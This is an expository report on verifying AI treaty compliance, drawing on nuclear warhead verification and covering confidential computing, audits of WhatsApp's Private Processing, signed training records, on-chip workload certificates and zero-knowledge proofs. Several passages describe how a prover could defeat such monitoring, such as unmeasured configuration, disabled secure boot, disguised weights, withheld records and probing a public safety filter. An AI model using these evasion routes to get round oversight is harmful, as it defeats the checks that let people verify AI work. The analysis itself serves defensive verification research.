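MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues caution in *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool* that random selection moves the authentication problem to another place and time without solving it. The inspector still has to find any fault in the unit taken home. The inspector also needs to know that the other unit has not changed since the selection, which is hard if it stays for months in a building the host controls. They recommend building equipment from small modules, which are easier to transport and cheaper to duplicate. In their view, a module's complexity matters less if the inspector can examine it at leisure in a laboratory at home.

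*Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* (Brotz, Polack and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the host supply the hardware that handles secret data and the inspector supply the program that runs on it. Each side would also have its own unit for receiving the non-secret result. The host can then be confident that its hardware has no hidden transmitter, and the inspector knows what the program is meant to calculate but must still check that the hardware runs it as written.

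### A detector built on a 1970s processor

Another option is to make the electronics so simple that both sides can understand every part. In *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, Kütt and Glaser (2019) judge that no earlier project in some thirty years of work had satisfied both host and inspector, and that most had used fairly complex or proprietary components. One American system ran a version of Windows XP.

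Kütt and Glaser's own device uses an Apple IIe home computer, whose 6502 processor was designed in the 1970s. The 6502 has 4,237 transistors, and enthusiasts have photographed it, mapped its circuits and built working replicas. Kütt and Glaser argue that a working backdoor would be extremely difficult to hide in the software because the processor has so little computing power. They also consider it implausible that a manufacturer forty years ago planted a flaw to defeat a warhead detector that nobody had yet designed.

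The device follows the template approach. Gamma rays strike a crystal, which gives off flashes of light that the equipment converts into voltage pulses. A larger pulse means a more energetic gamma ray. The computer sorts the pulses into 256 energy channels until it has counted 262,144 of them, which takes two to three minutes at the rate expected in an inspection. Welding rods containing thorium surround the crystal and produce a peak at a known energy, which the program uses to correct the scale. It then merges the channels into 12 broad bins and calculates

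χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ,

where Mᵢ is the count in bin *i* for the inspected item, Tᵢ is the count for the template, and the sum runs over all 12 bins. If the template has 100 counts in a bin and the item has 120, that bin adds 4 to the total. An item passes if the total is below a threshold, which the two states would have to negotiate because genuine warheads of one type also differ slightly.

Kütt and Glaser used cobalt-60 as the genuine item and the same cobalt with a weak caesium-137 source added as the fake. They measured each 150 times, and the two sets of χ² values were clearly separate. The program is about 4,000 bytes and needs less than 1,500 more to run. The spectra were essentially as good as those from a modern instrument, because the crystal limits the precision more than the computer does.

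The test shows that an old processor can do the calculation, but the sources were small laboratory samples and no hostile party tried to cheat. The argument from age applies only to the old chips, and Kütt and Glaser had to design two new cards to power the detector and digitise its pulses, though they published the plans. An inspector would still need proof that the 6502 in the box is unaltered, and they suggest using X-ray microscopy to check. The stored template is secret, so somebody has to guard it between inspections.

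*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) goes further and describes a system with no digital electronics. The system uses about 500 analogue components, such as resistors and capacitors, each about a centimetre in size.

### Comparing warheads without recording them

*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), by Glaser, the computer scientist Boaz Barak and the physicist Robert Goldston, proposes a way to verify warheads without producing secret measurements that need protection. It adapts the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

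The inspector first needs a reference warhead that is very likely to be genuine, perhaps one picked at random from a deployed missile. A beam of neutrons passes through the inspected object and strikes a set of detectors behind it. The counts would normally form an image of the object's interior, so the host secretly preloads each detector with the negative of the image expected from the reference warhead. For example, if a detector would count 1,000 neutrons with nothing in front of it and 600 with the reference warhead in place, the host preloads 400. An inspected warhead identical to the reference adds about 600, so every detector finishes at about 1,000 whatever the warhead looks like inside.

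Even the random variation in the counts reveals nothing about the warhead. Neutron counts follow a Poisson distribution, and so does the sum of two independent Poisson counts. The inspector therefore sees numbers scattered around 1,000 as chance alone would produce, and could have generated similar numbers without a warhead.

A dishonest host might present a fake together with a preload that matches the fake. To prevent this, the host prepares several preloads, and the inspector decides at random which to use on the reference and which on the other items. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, calculate that a cheating host escapes detection with a probability of at most

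1/*n* + β(1 − 1/*n*),

where *n* is the number of items including the reference, and β is the largest chance that a mismatched item and preload pass the test. With ten items and β at 0.1, the result is 0.19. Repeating the test lowers it. For one reference and one test item, a slide presentation by Glaser (2015) puts the inspector's confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five.

Philippe and colleagues built a small version with cubes of aluminium and steel in place of a warhead. Their detectors contain droplets that turn into visible bubbles when hit by neutrons, so the detectors have no electronics to tamper with. The team measured one arrangement identical to the reference and four altered ones, ten times each. The method confirmed the identical arrangement without revealing its pattern and could detect arrangements that differed significantly from the reference.

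The method protects secrets only if the host is honest. A fake leaves part of its image on the detectors, which may discourage cheating, but an honest mistake in the preload would also leak information. The method also cannot show that the reference is a real warhead, so it still depends on seals, guards and a credible way of choosing the reference.

### Applying these methods to AI chips

Electronics as simple as the 6502, which has a few thousand transistors, cannot replace AI chips, which need billions. AI chips also cannot be trusted on the grounds of age, because manufacturers are designing them and their attestation features now, when governments already have reasons to want backdoors. Simplicity could still help with separate equipment that monitors an AI cluster from outside, such as a network tap that both states have vetted.

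Joint design is also harder to apply to AI chips. The Trilateral partners could specify a new machine, but the chips in a data centre usually come from one or two companies that treat their designs as trade secrets. Two governments could more easily design a small monitoring device together than redesign a commercial GPU.

Random selection looks better suited to AI chips in one respect, because factories make them in large numbers and inspectors could take a few at little expense. But the inspectors would have to find a subtle alteration among billions of transistors. Dismantling one chip also cannot show whether somebody kept a copy of another chip's secret key. Anonymous purchases could protect a state from a supplier that tampers only with the chips it sells to that state, but not from a weakness in every chip of the model.

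The AVNG's designers could put a small program in permanent memory and expect it to stay there for years, but AI developers may change their software every week and must also update the protective layers to fix security flaws. If two states had to certify and authenticate every change, the checking would delay ordinary work or fall behind it. They could reduce the checking by freezing a small monitoring program and letting the rest change, provided the program still worked after those changes.

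The zero-knowledge comparison of warheads has no direct equivalent for AI. Two states can already compare hashes of AI models without revealing the models, but they have to trust the machine that calculates the hashes. In the warhead test, the neutrons pass through the object itself while the inspector watches the source and the detectors. No similar beam can show which computation a chip performed last month. The protocol's random choice can also be used for AI. A prover could commit to hashes of a whole training run before the verifier picks which segments to recompute, so it could not prepare honest records only for the segments the verifier would check.

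## Private AI services that attest to their users

Consumer products already use attestation, whereas the information barriers that laboratories built for warheads never got beyond demonstrations and exercises. Before an iPhone or WhatsApp sends certain requests to an AI model in a data centre, the user's device checks an attestation report, and it sends nothing if the check fails. The device is the verifier, and the company that offers the service is the prover.

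Apple and Meta built these services to protect users' privacy. Small AI models can run on a phone, but larger ones need a data centre, and a model can't summarise a message without access to the plain text. A cloud company could promise not to read or keep the message, but its users would have no way to check.

### A request to Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in 2024. The original servers use Apple's own chips, with the same security hardware as an iPhone. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the user's device builds a request from the prompt, the chosen model and some settings, and gets a short list of available servers. It checks that each server has a certificate showing that its hardware passed inspection, and that its measurement matches a software release in a public log. The device then encrypts the request so that only servers that passed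 both checks can read it.

The request travels through a relay run by another company, so Apple does not see the user's internet address. A single-use token shows that the request is legitimate without showing who sent it. The server runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the data. Apple left out the remote login and debugging tools that administrators normally use, and a server can run only code that Apple has signed and approved for it. Nobody can add code while the server is running, so the measurement is more informative than on a general-purpose machine, where an administrator could start another program later.

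Apple also inspects the hardware, taking high-resolution images of the components before it seals each server and activates a tamper switch. The server gets its certificate only after several teams have checked it again at the data centre while an outside observer monitors them. A treaty body could copy much of this procedure for AI chips if it could put its own people in the factory.

Users still have to trust Apple. The security company Trail of Bits warned in *PCC* (2024) that attestation gives users only limited guarantees, because Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. Apple could in principle certify a key that is not inside an inspected server. It also writes the phone software that does the checking. According to SecurityWeek, Apple has released the source code of the parts that check the servers' reports and enforce the use of the log, so outsiders can see what the checks are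 meant to do, but a treaty verifier would want to write its own checking software.

In June 2026, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that the service would also run in Google's data centres. Google Cloud lists Intel TDX, NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs and Google's Titan security chip among the components. InfoQ (2026) reported that Apple would keep running its own servers alongside Google's and planned to publish an updated security guide later in the year. If phones depend on Intel's and NVIDIA's keys as well as Apple's, forging an attestation may require help from more than one company. But all these companies are American, so a Chinese verifier would gain little from the change.

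### A request to WhatsApp's Private Processing

Meta offers a similar service for WhatsApp that can summarise unread messages and suggest wording. *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (Meta, 2025, last updated October 2026) describes confidential virtual machines on AMD processors with NVIDIA H100 GPUs. NCC Group (2025), a security firm that audited the service, explains that Cloudflare keeps the log of approved software and Fastly runs the relay between users and Meta.

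The app obtains an anonymous credential and then requests a connection through the relay. A load balancer that cannot identify the user picks a machine. The app sends the machine a nonce. The machine creates a new key pair and returns the public key with an attestation report. The report contains a hash of that key, which ties the encrypted connection to the machine that signed the report.

The app follows the chain of certificates from the report's signature to an AMD root key stored in the app itself. It also checks that AMD's firmware is recent enough and that the software's entries in Cloudflare's log are valid, unexpired and not withdrawn by Meta. It sends the message only if all these checks pass. The first machine may pass the message to models on other confidential machines, and these machines check one another's reports in the same way. A treaty verifier would need similar checks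 between machines, since a large AI system runs on many of them.

The log covers programs, AI models and system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives). Meta lets eligible researchers inspect the programs but keeps the models and prompts private. The log can therefore show that a model is an approved version without revealing the model. A state would need to do nearly the same to prove that a given service uses only the model that passed agreed tests.

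### Public logs and reproducible builds

A phone needs a list of the software hashes it should accept. If the company sent this list to each user separately, it could send one person a different list and direct that person to a machine running altered software. With a public log, the phone accepts only versions that everyone can see. The company could still log a malicious version, but the log entry would be evidence of it.

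Apple promises to publish each software release within 90 days of logging it, so people may use a version for weeks before outside researchers can inspect it. Delayed inspection may be enough to deter a company with a reputation to lose, but a state could do a great deal of forbidden training in 90 days. A treaty would probably have to require inspection before the software is used.

Logs also differ in how well they resist tampering. Apple says nobody can remove an entry from its log without detection. A common way to achieve this is a Merkle tree, which hashes the entries, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains. Changing any old entry changes the final hash, so anyone who saved the earlier hash can detect the change. Meta says Cloudflare's log is a list that Cloudflare maintains, not a Merkle tree. Users therefore have to trust Cloudflare not to rewrite it. Two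 rival states could avoid this problem by each keeping a full copy of the log.

Even a perfect log contains only hashes of machine code, which is hard for people to read. An auditor would rather read the source code, which a program called a compiler translates into machine code. But a dishonest company could publish harmless source code and log the hash of machine code compiled from different source code. The logged hash would match the attestation report every time, even though the auditor had read code that the service doesn't run.

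An auditor can detect this if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source code always produces the same file. Developers have to use a fixed version of every tool and library and remove anything that varies between builds, such as the date. Gloria Z describes a common substitute, in which a trusted service such as GitHub Actions compiles the code and signs a statement that the file came from that code. GitHub belongs to Microsoft, so a Chinese verifier would have to trust another American company.

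Neither service fully solves the problem. Apple publishes the machine code of every release but promised source code for only some of the most security-critical parts. At Meta, full reproducibility "remains challenging", according to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026).

### Settings left out of the measurement

Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's Private Processing before the service launched. Its *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) reports 12 weeks of work and 28 findings, eight of them of high severity. heise online's *Writing Help* reports another 21 findings from NCC Group's audit.

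The machines loaded configuration files after taking the measurement, so an insider at Meta who could change those files could have made a machine run malicious code and copy every message it handled. Phones would still have received a valid attestation report. The measurement also left out the hardware description that the hypervisor gives each virtual machine. Someone who controlled the hypervisor could have exploited this to read messages or keys from protected memory, again without invalidating the report. Neither attack required breaking AMD's cryptography or touching the hardware.

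Trail of Bits also found mistakes in how the system checked reports. The system accepted the firmware's own statement of its version, so compromised old firmware could have passed as new. The reports also contained no nonce, so an attacker who broke into one machine once could have reused its report indefinitely to pose as the service to any user who connected.

Meta fixed all four problems before launch. It now restricts the settings, checks the hardware descriptions during start-up, reads the firmware version from AMD's certificate and puts a nonce in each report. Researchers reported in July 2026 that attested connections could still be diverted. Of the 28 findings, Meta resolved 16 completely and four partly, and explained why it left eight minor ones unfixed. Trail of Bits concludes that the idea behind TEEs is sound but that other services are likely to have similar flaws.

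The unmeasured settings are the most worrying of these findings for a treaty. Meta hired the auditors to find gaps, but a state that intended to cheat would look for an unmeasured setting and keep it secret, and the verifier would keep receiving valid reports. The verifier would therefore have to audit the software and find everything that the software reads after the measurement. It would have to repeat this work after each update, and Meta updates the base system of its virtual machines every week.

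After the audit, Meta also began logging the identities of the processors it authorises, as a precaution against physical attacks. This is similar to the published list of processors that Rezabek and colleagues proposed.

### Extending attestation to NVIDIA's GPUs

Software in the confidential virtual machine has to check the GPU separately before sending it any data. NVIDIA has published few details of how this works. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the process on an H100 from patents, published code and experiments.

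The checking software first collects the GPU's chain of certificates. It uses its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate, so that a compromised driver cannot supply a false one, and checks with an NVIDIA service that every certificate is still valid. The GPU then sends a signed report with 64 records, each containing the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware. The software compares these hashes with the expected ones, which it gets from another NVIDIA service. If they all match, the user can allow the GPU to start work. The GPU and the virtual machine also establish secret keys to encrypt the data that passes between them.

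In Meta's design, the virtual machine checks the GPU as it starts and shuts down if the check fails. The phone relies on the measured software to carry out this check properly. The verifier also relies heavily on NVIDIA, which supplies the GPU's identity, the firmware and the hashes that the firmware should match. Gu and colleagues note that most of the relevant code is secret.

The H100 leaves data unencrypted in the memory packaged with the GPU and on NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs. The NVLink gap is serious because the largest models need several GPUs that constantly exchange data. Meta accepts these risks partly because the memory is hard to reach, NVLink is very fast, and nobody sells equipment for intercepting its traffic. A state might be able to build such equipment. Under a treaty, the prover usually owns the data already, so there is less danger in it reading the data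 than in it altering the data to make a forbidden computation look permitted.

Blackwell, the next generation, encrypts NVLink, but it is less clear whether it encrypts GPU memory. Asad and Grunseid (2026) say in the introduction to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that data stay encrypted in GPU memory. But their detailed list of what Blackwell encrypts includes only transfers to and from the main processor, the command channel, and NVLink. A cautious verifier should assume that the memory is still unencrypted.

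### The cost in speed

Companies will use confidential computing widely only if it doesn't slow their models down much. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) ran Meta's Llama 2 models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, on Intel processors protected by TDX or SGX. In most tests, the protection reduced the number of words produced per second by less than 10% and increased the time each word took by less than 20%. With the work spread over two processors, TDX's overhead rose to 12–24%. On H100 GPUs, output fell by 4–8%, and by less with larger workloads.

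Asad and Grunseid tested eight Blackwell B200 GPUs with Intel TDX. They work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, but they ran each test with and without protection on the same machine.

| Work on B200 GPUs | GPUs | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|
| Inference, Qwen3-8B, standard software | 1 | 34–39% |
| Inference, Qwen2.5-72B, modified software | 1 | 1.2% (median), 6.5% (worst) |
| Inference, MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters) | 4 | about 1.5% |
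| Inference, MiniMax-M2.7 | 8 | about 3% |
| Inference, MiniMax-M2.7, short answers | 8 | about 14% |
| Training, in-house models of about 41–43 billion parameters | 8 | 10–13% |

The calculations themselves are hardly any slower. Much of the cost comes from the commands that the main processor sends to the GPU, each of which takes about 12 microseconds longer because of the encryption. In a test with another model, each step in producing text needed about 185 commands, so the expected delay was

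185 × 12 µs ≈ 2.2 milliseconds.

The measured time per step rose from 4.5 to 6.8 milliseconds, close to the prediction. Software that bundles the commands removes most of this delay. The standard software also made the GPU wait while each result was copied back, and a software change fixed that.

The slowdown in training is harder to reduce, because all of it comes from encrypted traffic between GPUs. Asad and Grunseid also used only one machine, so they did not measure traffic between machines, and the largest training runs use thousands of GPUs across many machines. Even a 10% loss would add about $50 million to the cost of a $500 million run, which a company would be unlikely to pay unless a customer or a government insisted.

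Confidential mode also limits what a verifier can measure. It disables the usual tools for recording a GPU's activity, because the records could reveal secrets. Gloria Z suggests that a verifier could compare a chip's performance counters with the work its owner has declared, but Meta notes that confidential mode blocks outside access to those counters. NVIDIA would have to provide a more limited measurement that helped a verifier and still protected users.

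### Who would pay for verification tools

Gloria Z hopes that commercial demand for private AI will pay for much of treaty verification, because both need similar technology. A company that wants to prove it can't read its users' messages has to provide attestation, a public log and software that outsiders can audit, without giving away its models. A treaty inspector could request the same attestation reports that customers' phones already request. The company could also add rules to the measured software, such as sending every prompt through a safety filter or regularly logging how much computation it has done.

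Developments since 2024 support part of this argument. Apple has extended its service beyond its own chips and data centres, NVIDIA has encrypted the links between its GPUs, and Meta has paid for two audits. There also seems to be some demand for independent checks. InfoQ reports that DigiCert, which issues digital certificates, is providing attestation for Google's cloud separately from Google's own verification. However, the chips still contain their makers' keys.

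The main objection, which Gloria Z concedes, is that a company gains little from resisting a hostile state. Meta, for example, tolerates unencrypted NVLink. That is a reasonable business decision when attackers can't buy the equipment they would need, but a treaty could not rely on it. Gloria Z also expects companies to put off updates, ignore withdrawn keys or let signature checks become a formality through routine neglect, and an attacker would look for these weaknesses first.

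Apple is a partial exception, because it plans for skilled attackers with physical access to its servers. It inspects its hardware closely, but it also hides users' identities and spreads their requests over many servers, so that an attacker who controls one server cannot target a particular person. Hiding identities and spreading requests would not help a treaty verifier, because the prover would control all the servers and would be trying to run forbidden work rather than find one person's messages.

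Commercial demand is therefore most likely to lead to tools that check declared workloads. It is much less likely to lead to tools that check whether all workloads have been declared, because a WhatsApp user has no reason to pay for evidence about Meta computers that don't handle their messages. Governments would probably have to fund that work.

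## Signed records of how a model was trained, tested or run

A treaty verifier would need evidence about past work, including training runs that ended months earlier. Signed execution records could provide this evidence by tying an output or a model to the code, data and weights used to produce it. By contrast, a phone that connects to WhatsApp's Private Processing checks which software is on the server at that moment, but receives nothing that would later convince someone else that a particular model produced a particular answer.

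Such a record builds on an ordinary attestation report, which has a spare field that software inside the TEE can fill. An audited program loads the inputs and hashes them, does the work, and hashes the result. It then fills the field with a value such as

*d* = H(operation ‖ challenge ‖ input hashes ‖ output hashes),

where the challenge is a nonce or a timestamp. The processor signs *d* together with the measurement of the program. The measurement tells the verifier which program calculated *d*, and an auditor who has read that program can confirm that it hashes the files it actually uses. As with any attestation report, the verifier has to trust the audit and the chip maker.

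### From a training run to a served answer

Suppose a company has agreed to serve only models that pass a test for dangerous biological knowledge. It trains a model, compresses the weights to make the model cheaper to run, tests the compressed version and puts it into service. The four records might look like this, with each hash shortened to four characters:

| Record | Inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|
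| Training | code a3f0, data 5b19, starting weights 0e72 | weights 7c41 |
| Compression | code 66d5, weights 7c41 | weights d208 |
| Test | code and questions 91be, weights d208 | 3 of 500 dangerous questions answered |
| Service | prompt e5c7, weights d208 | answer 2fa9 |

The verifier checks the four signatures and then follows the hashes from one record to the next. Training produced model 7c41, compression turned it into d208, and d208 was tested and later used to generate the answer. A user who kept the prompt and the answer can hash both and confirm that they match the last record. The verifier learns the model's history and test score without seeing the weights or the data.

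If the company retrained the model slightly after the test, the new weights would have a different hash, such as 44ab. The verifier would notice that a service record containing 44ab had no matching test record. If the starting weights, 0e72, came from somewhere else and have no record of their own, the verifier knows nothing about how they were made.

A hash hides a file's contents unless someone can guess them. A verifier who suspects that the company trained on a certain public dataset can hash that dataset and look for a match. Short prompts are easy to guess too. The company can prevent this by mixing a secret random number into each hash, and can reveal the number later if it has to prove what the file was.

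### Early records of training

AICert, from the company Mithril Security, was an early prototype. It used a trusted platform module (TPM), a small security chip that stores and signs measurements. According to the company, the TPM measured the whole software stack and used its last two registers for the training inputs and the final weights. Future of Life Institute's *Verifiable Training of AI Models* describes a proof of concept that used fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on an existing model, in place of a full training run.

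In its *AICert v1.0* announcement, Mithril Security told developers that they could now use AICert certificates to prove they had not trained on copyrighted or personal data. Its *AICert tech overview* correctly makes a narrower claim, that a certificate proves only that a specific piece of code ran on some data. Someone else must still check what the code and data contain. AICert also required trust in the cloud provider.

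*AIBoMGen* (2026), a prototype from Ghent University, has the training platform act as a neutral observer, producing and signing a list of the datasets, model details and environment for every training job. This could work for companies that rent computers from the same platform. Two rival states would first have to agree on who runs it.

### Tests that keep both sides' secrets

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to test a model without letting the auditor copy it or showing the developer the test questions, since the developer could train the model to pass. The auditor and the developer each check a TEE's attestation report, then send the TEE the test and the model in encrypted form. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, so that neither the test code nor the model can interfere with the signing, and publishes a signed score in a public log. When the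 model goes into service, another TEE loads it only if its hash matches the logged one. Each answer comes with a record that links the model, the prompt, the answer and the score.

The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on ordinary processors in AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of a TEE. The model had to be compressed to 4 bits per weight to fit. On 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, it produced 1.84 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, against 202 for an unprotected GPU. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the GPU's $0.12. Most of the difference comes from not using a GPU, since an unprotected ordinary processor cost $2.61. Schnabl and colleagues guessed that a version with a confidential GPU might cost about five times as much as unprotected work. That now looks too pessimistic, given the small losses that Chrapek and colleagues measured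 on H100s.

The design proves that particular weights received a particular score, provided that Amazon's hardware and keys are sound. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running every step on TEEs from several makers, so that each party can later choose which signature to believe. This is attractive for a treaty because an American and a Chinese chip could sign the same test result, and each state could rely on its own chip. But a breach of any one of the TEEs could then expose the secrets.

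They also allow a developer to test a compressed model and serve the full one, with a record showing that the first came from the second. This is risky because the record does not prove that the full model would get the same score on a test for dangerous abilities. In their own experiment, the compressed model answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly and the full one 58.9%, though the two setups also differed in other ways. A treaty should require a test of the exact weights in service.

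### Records for training on a GPU

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extends signed records to training and to GPUs. The system runs in an Intel TDX virtual machine with one NVIDIA H100, and each record includes the GPU's own attestation. It can record data preparation, training, fine-tuning, compression, testing, single answers and whole chat sessions.

Training data caused the main difficulty. A large dataset does not fit in protected memory, so it stays on a disk that the operator controls, and the training program reads it in random order. If the program hashed the dataset once at the start, the operator could change it afterwards. The system therefore hashes each item at the moment of use and multiplies the results together:

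MSH(D) = ∏ *h*(*dᵢ* ‖ *i*),

where *dᵢ* is item number *i*, *h* turns it into a large number, and the multiplication is modulo a 2,048-bit prime. A product is the same in any order, so shuffling does not affect the result. Including the number *i* exposes an operator who supplies one item in place of another. The method works only if the program reads every item exactly once.

Chantasantitam and colleagues put the overhead below 11% for common operations. They calculate it as a share of the total time, however, and a few results in their own tables are slightly above 11%. The increases over the time without records are larger:

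| Work, with datasets read from disk | Time without records | Time with records | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting properties of a full dataset | 332 min | 577 min | 74% |
| Training GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 401 min | 425 min | 6% |
| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B | 258 min | 262 min | 1% |
| Compressing Llama-3.1-8B | 774 s | 813 s | 5% |
| Testing Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark | 7.8 min | 8.8 min | 13% |
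| Llama-3.1-8B, chat session of 50 prompts | 227 s | 256 s | 13% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, single prompt | 14.5 s | 43.3 s | 198% |

The relative overhead is high for a single prompt because the system spends about 27 seconds hashing the model and other inputs, however little work follows. In a chat session, that time is spread over many answers. Hashing one item of data takes about 2.4 milliseconds, which is significant when the program only counts words but negligible when it trains a large model. Both columns of times come from machines already running TDX, so the difference between them doesn't include the slowdown from TDX itself.

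The records can prove which data, settings and code produced which weights, provided that Intel's and NVIDIA's hardware works correctly. The design does not aim to protect against physical attacks or side channels, which are leaks through things like timing or power use. Chantasantitam and colleagues checked their protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches for ways to defeat a security protocol, and found none, but they also assumed for this check that the hardware works correctly.

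The evidence for training comes from a very small model on one GPU, and Chantasantitam and colleagues leave training on many machines to future work. A verifier of a large run would have to combine records from every machine and deal with any that an operator had corrupted.

Because answers vary by chance, a developer could also run a test many times and hand over only the best result, even though every record would be true. For answers served to users, Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest that the verifier publish challenges that expire and ask for records of whole sessions instead of single answers. A treaty could similarly fix in advance how many test attempts count.

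### Proof that a safety filter ran

Some agreements might require a safety filter on a model's answers. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) shows how to produce records for this case. It uses OpenClaw, an AI agent (a program that lets a model carry out tasks with tools). A public filter program runs in an AWS Nitro Enclave and handles everything that goes into and out of the developer's private agent. The enclave's measurement covers the filter but not the agent, which the developer loads afterwards. For each answer, the enclave signs a hash of the prompt and the answer.

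Running in the enclave made filtering and answering 25–38% slower, and signing took another tenth of a second. The machine cost 18.5 times as much per hour as the cheapest one that could run the agent without protection, but still only 19 cents. Jin and colleagues changed a line of the filter in ten trials, a byte of the signed report in 100 and the answer in another 100, and the user's check detected the change every time.

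The AI models, GPT-5.1 for the agent and Llama Guard 3 for one of the filters, ran on services outside the enclave. The record can show that the measured program was written to call those services, but the verifier has to trust the companies that run them about which model replied. That would be a serious gap in verifying a treaty, where the main question may be which model was used.

The filter, Llama Guard, caught only 54% of the unsafe content in the test. Because the filter is public, a dishonest developer can privately try ways around it until one works. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against advertising the record as proof of safety.

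### Chips that record every job

In all these prototypes, the prover decides which work to record. It could restart the same machine without the recording software and do forbidden work, and every record it handed over would still be true.

The measurements in an attestation report record what a machine loaded, but they do not stop it from loading something else. Baker and colleagues would prevent this with secure boot, a start-up control that lets a chip run only approved system software. If secure boot kept the approved software in place permanently, that software could make a record of every job. Baker and colleagues call these records workload certificates.

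When starting a job, the prover would declare whether the job is training or inference and where in memory the weights and data are. The system software would check this declaration against what the chips do. Hashing only the input and output files would not be enough, because a prover could disguise a new model's weights as harmless output. Training has recognisable features, such as chips repeatedly combining their results, but Baker and colleagues consider detecting deliberately disguised weights and data an open problem.

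The prover might also delete or withhold a record. The simplest proposed remedy is a permanent counter of records on each chip. If the counter stands at 1,204 and the prover supplies 1,203 records, one is missing. A verifier could also add up the chip-hours in all the records and compare the sum with the total that the prover's chips must have worked. A stricter option is for chips to slow down unless the verifier confirms receiving their records.

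All of this fails if the prover can turn off secure boot, which many chips allow. An update could remove the option, though manufacturers that have tried this left flaws that people exploited. Alternatively, the chip could have a second counter that advances whenever it runs unapproved software. The prover could also connect recording chips to chips that record nothing, so the chips would have to check one another's certificates before working together. The manufacturer normally decides which software is approved, so a treaty would have to transfer that power to the verifier or share it.

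Hidden data centres would send the verifier no records, so Baker and colleagues add a further step, a compliance-locked chip that cannot run forbidden work wherever it is. The chip might need regular licences from the verifier, or it might check for itself whether work follows the rules. It would have to resist tampering, and inspectors would still need other ways to find older chips and factories that make unlocked ones.

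A state would have good reason to fear such chips, since a rival that could withhold licences could shut down its AI industry. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. They also describe a milder arrangement in which the prover's own chips issue the licences while the verifier watches the messages, so the verifier would know about every licence but could not block one. This seems much easier for a government to accept, but the verifier would lose the ability to stop a violation.

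In July 2025, Baker and colleagues judged that on-chip verification was not ready, because the security features of current and next-generation AI chips were unlikely to withstand a determined state. They expect that, without a major effort, the designs will have flaws that let a state get around the records. They say the existing features might still turn out to be good enough, though attacks published since then make this less likely. They also say states could begin with other methods and add on-chip records later.

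### Proofs that need no trusted chip

A zero-knowledge proof, the method that the warhead protocol adapts, could replace the chip's signature. The proof is a file that shows a calculation is correct without revealing the secret numbers in it, and anyone can check it on an ordinary computer. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) surveys these systems and their overhead.

The developer first publishes a commitment to the weights, a short fingerprint that it cannot later match to different weights. It then writes the model's calculation as equations in whole numbers modulo a prime. Most of the work in a model is matrix multiplication, and each entry of the product is a long sum. A method called sumcheck proves that such a sum is correct. In each round, the verifier sends a random number and the developer replies with a short polynomial, which halves the number of terms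 left to check. A sum of 2ⁿ terms therefore takes *n* rounds, so a sum of about a million terms takes 20 and leaves one value to check. A developer that claimed a false sum would have to keep its replies consistent without knowing the next random number, and would almost certainly fail. In practice, the developer gets the random numbers by hashing its own earlier messages, so it can write the whole proof alone.

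Generating the proof takes far more computation than running the model, because the proof has to account for every intermediate value. Proving one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model uses about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total. The work fits on one GPU only because the software handles the layers one at a time.

The time needed to prove inference has fallen quickly. In 2024, zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed 2,048 tokens. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves 4,096 tokens of a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one newer GPU. The proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and costs about 6.4 cents. But it is not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 such proofs would leak a secret model's weights. According to Solberg, Anthropic's FlashProve does hide the weights. It handles a model with 400.7 billion parameters, of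 which each token uses 16 billion, and proves about 111 tokens a second on one H100. By default, each proof covers a window of 1,024 tokens and confirms only the model's choice of the next token. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) puts FlashProve's proving time at 71 to 93 times that of ordinary prompt processing.

These prices would already be acceptable for some tests. At Sable's rate, proving a model's replies to 10,000 test questions, with 4,096 tokens for each question and reply, would cost about $640 and keep one GPU busy for 11 days. A state with a secret model would need a proof that hides the weights, and proofs for a much larger model would cost more, but neither problem would probably rule out an occasional test.

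Xia and colleagues report that proving a single fine-tuning step takes 122 to 249 seconds on models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. If that ratio held for a full training run costing $500 million, the proof would cost about $500 billion. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) avoids proving each step. It proves that a finished model reaches a claimed level of performance on inputs chosen by an auditor, which takes 15.7 to 130.6 seconds for a 512-token challenge on models of 0.125 to 13 billion parameters. Because the proof covers only the finished model, proving time does not depend on the length of the training run, but the proof also cannot show how much computation the run used or whether it followed agreed code.

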